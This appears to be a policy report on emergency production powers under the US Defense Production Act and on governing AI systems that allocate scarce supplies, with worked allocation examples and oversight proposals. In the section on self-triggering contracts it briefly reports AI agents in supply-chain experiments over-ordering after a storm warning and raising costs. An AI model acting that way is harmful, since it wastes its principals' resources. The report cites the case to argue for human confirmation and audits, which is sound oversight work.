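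Suppose 50 suppliers start early and 50 start late, and the yearly change in output typically varies by about 20 percentage points between suppliers. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 8 points, so the trial would probably detect a gain of 12 percent but miss one of 3 percent. It might detect smaller gains in delivery times if those vary less.

Measurement in the trial should start on the day the software arrives, because output may fall at first while staff correct old data and learn the system. If a factory produces 5 percent less than normal for three months and then 3 percent more, it needs five months at the higher rate to make up the loss. Over a six-month emergency, it would produce slightly less than if it had never installed the software. The Navy should report the early months separately, instead of giving only the best result from each pilot.

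Normal production still would not show how well a supplier can surge, so the Navy could place surprise orders for twice the usual number of a few parts and count how many pass inspection after 30, 60 and 90 days. It should order the same parts from both groups and make sure neither gets its metal or castings first. For each day that production stops, the supplier should record whether it was waiting for a plan, a worker, a material, a machine, a building or an approval. If the group using AI loses fewer days to planning but makes no more valves, the records will show what the Navy needs to buy instead.

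## Who should command surge capacity and the AI that runs it

When filters or rocket motors run short, somebody has to decide which customers go without. Somebody also has to pay for spare capacity in the years before an emergency, and declare when the emergency begins and ends. An AI system could advise on these decisions or make some of them. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president the main emergency production powers, many of which the president has delegated to the heads of departments.

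### Who declares an emergency

The president can use the Act without declaring an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president may put government orders first whenever this seems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To ration a material, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise seriously disrupt civilian supply.

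Presidents have read "national defense" in the Defense Production Act broadly. President Trump officially determined that shortfalls in energy production were a defence risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). President Biden used the Act for clean energy. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

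A broad definition of defence is useful because nobody can list in advance every product an emergency will require. A narrow military definition would have excluded Covid-19 vaccines. But if almost everything counts as defence, too many orders get priority and the rating soon means little, as happened with A-1 ratings in 1941.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 7688, would allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The new condition might have caused little delay in 2020, because the health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January, six weeks before the president declared a national one. It could be a bigger obstacle for the Defense Department, which according to Bown placed an estimated 300,000 priority-rated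 orders a year for ordinary military purchases. The department would need a declared emergency before it could use priority orders to rebuild missile stocks ahead of a war.

### Who pays for readiness

The Act also lets the government pay for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, purchases and purchase commitments. With a purchase commitment, the government might promise to buy up to 200 filters a week for five years if nobody else wants them. The maker can then borrow for a new production line, and the government pays little if other buyers take the filters.

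Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for such work since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion from a single pandemic law. For fiscal 2027 the Defense Department requested $30.4 billion, more than twice that total, of which $5.6 billion is for missiles and munitions. The department's spending also depends on the yearly budget, which can hinder a surge. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap law signed in September 2026 barred the use of defence funds to start new production or raise production rates until 11 December.

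Command of surge capacity involves a trade-off between speed and supervision. Purchases and subsidies totalling more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. H.R. 7688 would raise that threshold to $100 million and require only written notice above it. This would help in a crisis, but it would also remove a check on spending between crises, when there is usually time for a vote.

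Recent spending shows why that check matters. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in 2025. To comply with budget rules, they did not specify its purpose in the law. The Energy Department has promised $42 million of it for a gas pipeline and set aside up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. Officials announced several projects alongside Republicans in competitive races. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes a further plan to spend up to $150 million on refineries.

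Some of these projects may be useful in an emergency. Armies need fuel, and another award will pay for transmission lines while grid equipment is scarce. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether the same money would have produced more emergency output elsewhere.

### When rivals may plan together

The president must find that conditions may threaten national defence before competitors can use the Act's voluntary agreements to plan production together. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026) contains such a finding for munitions, dated 11 June 2026 and based on limited capacity and fragile supply chains. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* lists solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the scarcest parts.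 According to ExecutiveGov, a Pentagon official called the power "a way for us to communicate and leverage industry".

Suppose two makers of rocket motors each plan to build a test stand, while both are running out of igniters. If they can compare plans, one can build a stand for both and the other can invest in igniters. But they could also use the meeting to fix prices or keep a new competitor out. A government official should therefore attend, and smaller firms should be able to see what the members agreed. The June finding only permits agreements, so the firms and the department still have to negotiate them.

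### Powers that keep expiring

Most of the Act's powers, including those to rate orders and fund capacity, are temporary, though its protections for voluntary agreements are permanent. The temporary powers lapsed after 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them in November until 30 January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records the next extension, to 30 September 2026. September's stopgap law then moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), so in early December most of the Act was again within days of lapsing.

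An expiry date is supposed to make lawmakers review a power before they renew it. Extensions of a few months in spending laws bring little review and leave it uncertain whether the power will continue. The power has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the whole of the Gulf War.

It would be better to keep the basic law in place for longer and put short limits on each use of it. H.R. 7688 would partly do this. It would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit the president's control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year (US House of Representatives, 2026). The president could extend that control once, by up to 180 days, if they personally reported to Congress that it was essential.

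### The European and Finnish systems

The European Union's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, separates declaring an emergency from managing it. National governments, meeting in the Council, activate the emergency mode for up to six months at a time, and the European Commission then coordinates the response. The Commission can ask a company to put certain orders first, but the company may refuse if it explains why. This protects firms from arbitrary demands but gives the Commission less control over scarce goods than an American rating would. The law does not cover medicines or weapons, so officials would have to manage a vaccine shortage under separate health rules.

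Finland relies more on preparation than on emergency orders. Its National Emergency Supply Agency holds stocks of goods such as fuel and grain, and plans for crises with groups of companies from each industry. A levy on energy pays for much of this, so readiness depends less on each year's budget. In March 2020, when many countries had almost no masks, the agency could open its own store. But a standing agency with its own money still needs somebody to check its purchases. The Finnish agency also bought Chinese masks that turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals, and its head resigned.

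### One scarce filter

The differences between these ways of governing are clearer in a shortage. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 sterile filters a week. Vaccine makers want 900, and the makers of a cancer drug want 300. The vaccine makers would use their first 600 filters to make doses for old and sick people, preventing one death for every 10 filters. They would use the other 300 to make doses for healthy young adults, preventing one death for every 100. The cancer drug would prevent one death for every 20 filters.

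| How the filters are shared | Vaccine | Cancer drug | Deaths prevented per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rating for the vaccine only | 900 | 100 | 68 |
| Open bidding, with far more money for the vaccine | 900 | 100 | 68 |
| Equal percentage cut for everyone | 750 | 250 | 74 |
| Central allocation with accurate figures | 700 | 300 | 76 |
| Companies lend 200 filters a week from stock | 900 | 300 | 78 |
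| Earlier purchase commitment added 200 a week | 900 | 300 | 78 |

Supporters of central command can point out that only a central authority sees both products and can override contracts. McGrath and colleagues cite a study of past mobilisations that found a persistent need for centralised economic planning. But in this example, an official who only gives the vaccine a priority rating prevents eight fewer deaths a week than one with accurate figures. Such figures are hard to get. Bown notes that in 2020 defence staff rationed supplies among vaccine makers while an independent regulator decided which vaccines people could use, so the staff could not know which plants would matter most.

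With delegated budgets, the government gives each health programme money and lets its managers buy what they need. A vaccine manager who knows that the last 200 filters do little good might spend the money on nurses instead, which would free those filters for the cancer drug. Delegation therefore uses knowledge that a ministry may lack. It fails if one programme has enough money to buy everything, or if managers can spend the money only on filters.

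Voluntary networks can respond quickly to a filter shortage because their member companies already hold spare filters. If the members hold 2,000 between them, they can cover the shortage for ten weeks. But they may refuse to share because each fears it will need its own stock later, and a small drug maker outside the network may get nothing.

A purchase commitment avoids the dispute, but only if somebody foresaw a shortage of this filter. Suppose the extra production line cost $32 million, the sum the American government gave Cytiva to expand in 2020. If each life is valued at $1.3 million, as in the vaccine reserve estimates, the line would repay its cost in about two and a half weeks of emergency if officials would otherwise have given the vaccine a simple rating, but in about 12 weeks if they would otherwise have shared the filters well. Good allocation therefore makes some spare capacity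 less urgent.

The equal cut does surprisingly well for a rule that doesn't require anyone to estimate how many deaths each use of the filters prevents. It is probably the best rule for the first few days, before officials have better information. But companies can exploit it by exaggerating their orders. If the vaccine makers asked for 1,800 filters, the cut would give them 857, and deaths prevented would fall to about 70. Officials could limit orders to past use, but a new vaccine has no past use, so they would have to check how many filters its plants could handle.

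On these figures, a government should first prepare networks and purchase commitments. If those fall short, it should start with an equal cut and let one named official change the shares as evidence arrives. That official should have to publish the reasons for each change, because the figures on deaths prevented also depend on moral choices, such as whether to count lives or years of life.

### Sharing across borders

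The problem is harder when the factory and the patients are in different countries. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India accused the United States of an "export embargo" on vaccine supplies, and President Macron of France made a similar charge. Bown calls the charge factually incorrect because there was no ban. But priority ratings put six American vaccine networks ahead of other buyers, and a foreign plant waiting behind them may have seen little difference between this and a ban. The complaints contributed to the American decision that June to remove the ratings from three vaccines.

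Other restrictions were more direct. From January 2021 the European Union required permits to export vaccines, and Italy used this rule to block a shipment to Australia. India held back most of its vaccine exports for about half of that year. In April 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to make 3M, an American company, send 167 million masks to the United States from its plants in China, which shows that emergency powers can extend to a company's factories abroad.

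American officials also knew little about what foreign plants needed. They began working with European officials in March 2021 and with Indian officials in April, and then directed some scarce supplies abroad. Bown concludes that the earlier division of supplies was almost certainly not the best one for the world.

Countries may underinvest in surge capacity when much of the benefit goes to their neighbours. If a new production line costs $30 million and is worth $20 million to the host country and $40 million to its neighbours, the host will not pay for it alone, although everyone would gain by sharing the cost. Bown and Bollyky proposed a vaccine investment and trade agreement to coordinate subsidies between countries, but governments did not adopt it.

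The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 that deals with part of this. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to the organisation, at least half of that as donations. The agreement can't take effect until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, and 60 countries ratify the agreement. It also concentrates on finished products, so a country could keep its promise about vaccines and still supply its own plants first with filters that every other country needs. Governments with large suppliers could agree now to share such inputs by a fixed formula, and could tell each other who their suppliers are before a crisis.

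### Contracts that trigger themselves

McGrath and colleagues want some emergency contracts to include automated triggers. For example, a report of a damaged wing part would pass through a secure data system and quickly become a request to approved suppliers. The triggers would be combined with spending powers and measures of readiness that officials had approved beforehand, so people would still set the rules.

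The danger of letting software start surge production is that it may act on a false alarm. Suppose a real emergency happens once in 20 years and the software checks for one every week. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, there will be about one false alarm for every real emergency, and if one in 100 does, there will be about ten. Ordering extra plastic because of a false alarm is a nuisance, but making a car-parts factory abandon its customers could ruin the firm. An enemy could also fake the reports the software relies on, and a sudden switch to war production might convince a rival that an attack was coming.

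Human approval would add little delay by comparison. In the drug shortage from the first section, a normal contracting cycle leaves hospitals about 1,370 crates short, while a two-day wait for an official to confirm a trigger would leave them only about 23 short. Nearly all the benefit comes from agreeing the contract in advance.

McGrath and colleagues list untrusted models and incompatible data among the unsolved problems, and AI agents in the supply-chain experiments raised costs by over-ordering after a storm warning. Automatic triggers are therefore best for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as reserving materials or calling in staff. These steps could expire after three days unless an official confirms them.

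A plant manager should be able to switch off the AI that directs production without asking permission, because waiting could ruin a batch or injure someone. A second person should have to confirm that the fault is gone before anyone switches the AI back on. During an emergency, a minister might authorise AI to direct production across an industry, but only in plants that have already used it and can run without it. No single official or company should be able to switch off every plant remotely, since an intruder could steal that power.

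### Who answers for an allocation error

Suppose an AI planner uses an old file and estimates that the cancer drug prevents one death for every 200 filters, when the correct figure is one for every 20. It would then send 900 filters to the vaccine and 100 to the drug. Over four weeks, about 32 more people would die than under the best allocation, even though every filter was delivered exactly as planned.

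Their families might find nobody to sue. Under the Defense Production Act, "no person shall be held liable for damages or penalties" that result from complying with an order under the Act. This protection is reasonable for the filter maker, which has to obey and could otherwise be sued by every customer it let down. It is less clear whether it would protect an AI company whose software had drafted the order, and officials could blame that software.

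The official who signs the allocation should answer for it and for the choice to rely on AI. The AI company's contract, signed before an emergency, should make it liable for faults that it concealed or promised to prevent. If companies had to pay for every bad outcome, few would offer their systems in a crisis, because even a sensible allocation of scarce medicine leaves some people without it. A public fund could compensate patients and firms that lose supplies without making them prove who was at fault.

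Investigators must be able to reconstruct each decision, so the system should keep the data it used, the options it rejected and any changes people made. The official should also have a realistic chance to disagree. Someone who has to approve 4,000 allocations an hour can't properly review them, so people should review the rules and the unusually harmful cases, and let the AI handle the rest.

### Whether a state can compel an AI company

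A government that needs more of an AI service that a company already sells could plausibly use a priority rating, since the Act covers services as well as goods. Under the health department's rules, as Bown reads them, a firm may have to accept rated orders up to the amount it supplied in the previous two years. Refusal can lead to fines or prison. A cloud company might then have to serve vaccine plants before advertisers.

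Compelling a company to change its product would be harder. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual safeguards falls outside the two-year rule because it has never sold one. It is unclear whether courts would accept this argument for software. The government's ability to take a model away is better established, as the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed.

The government can also punish a company for refusing, as it did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but excluding the company does not give the government the service it wanted.

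Both sides of such a dispute have good arguments. Voters choose their government but not the executives of AI companies, and a company should not be able to veto a country's vaccine production. But the developer may know that its model is too unreliable for a particular job, and a company's refusal is one of the few things that can quickly obstruct an unlawful order. Anthropic's objection concerned surveillance and weapons, so it is not evidence that the company would have refused to help a vaccine plant.

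The company and the government could settle most of this in advance. A contract could list the emergency uses the company accepts, require it to give several months' notice before withdrawing, and place a copy of the model with an independent custodian. Plants could use the copy only for the listed work. This would protect production if the two sides had a dispute, without letting officials use the model for any purpose they liked.

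### Weapons, and rulers who need nobody

Emergency capacity can be used for attack as well as defence. One example is the factory that Divergent said could switch from car frames to cruise missiles in an afternoon. Biological production is more worrying because its purpose is easier to hide. Iraq made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, which it told United Nations inspectors was an animal-feed factory. A country that prepared to grow edible bacteria or vaccines on a huge scale would have some of the same equipment.

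This is a reason to inspect the reserve rather than give it up. A government determined to make biological weapons could build a secret plant anyway, and would need far more than fermentation tanks. Plants for mRNA vaccines are also less suited to making such weapons, because they do not grow the disease agent. Reserve plants could let foreign inspectors compare batch records with the materials that came in. Staff may also report an illegal product, but a highly automated plant has few of them.

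Binder extends this concern to the whole state. Governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and this dependence has helped make rulers accountable. An automated economy could fund the state and build its weapons without its citizens. Binder compares the result to countries whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

The comparison has limits, because Norway has large oil revenues and its voters still remove governments, so institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive it. Binder also assumes full automation, which is far beyond software that reschedules a shipyard, and does not think the outcome is inevitable. But a smaller version of the problem could appear much earlier. If one office controlled the AI that allocated fuel, medicine and machine parts, it could quietly withhold supplies from a hostile city or company and claim that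 the software had made the decision.

Who owns the capacity therefore matters, as well as the rules for its use. Several companies, regions and public bodies could each control some of the plants, and courts could stop an unlawful allocation. This would slow coordination, which is a real drawback in a pandemic, but the equal cut would limit the delay by giving everyone a default to follow while they argued.

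### Testing the safeguards

Published allocation rules would make favouritism easier to detect and let companies prepare. But they would also help companies exaggerate their needs, and would show an enemy which products a country values most. A government could publish the method and the results but disclose weapons quantities only to a committee of lawmakers.

Audits have to begin during the emergency. Congress told the GAO to monitor the federal response to Covid-19 as it happened, and the GAO's reports appeared early enough to influence later contracts. Auditors could take a random sample of the AI's allocations every week and ask a separate team to repeat the decisions without seeing the AI's answers. Auditors should look especially at customers who received nothing, because those customers may have no contract to complain about.

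Departments also need practice. The Defense Department was placing 300,000 rated orders a year, but the Department of Homeland Security placed fewer than 400 in 2019, and many health officials had hardly heard of the system before the pandemic. A joint drill could rehearse the filter shortage with two countries, one filter maker and companies that produce both medicines. One team would allocate the filters with AI and another without it. The organisers would put a false figure in the data, cut the AI's connection halfway through, and record how long each team took to notice the error and get filters across the border.

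The drill should finish with an order to end the emergency. The next morning, the organisers would check how many priority ratings were still active, which officials could still see companies' private data, and whether the AI could still place an order.
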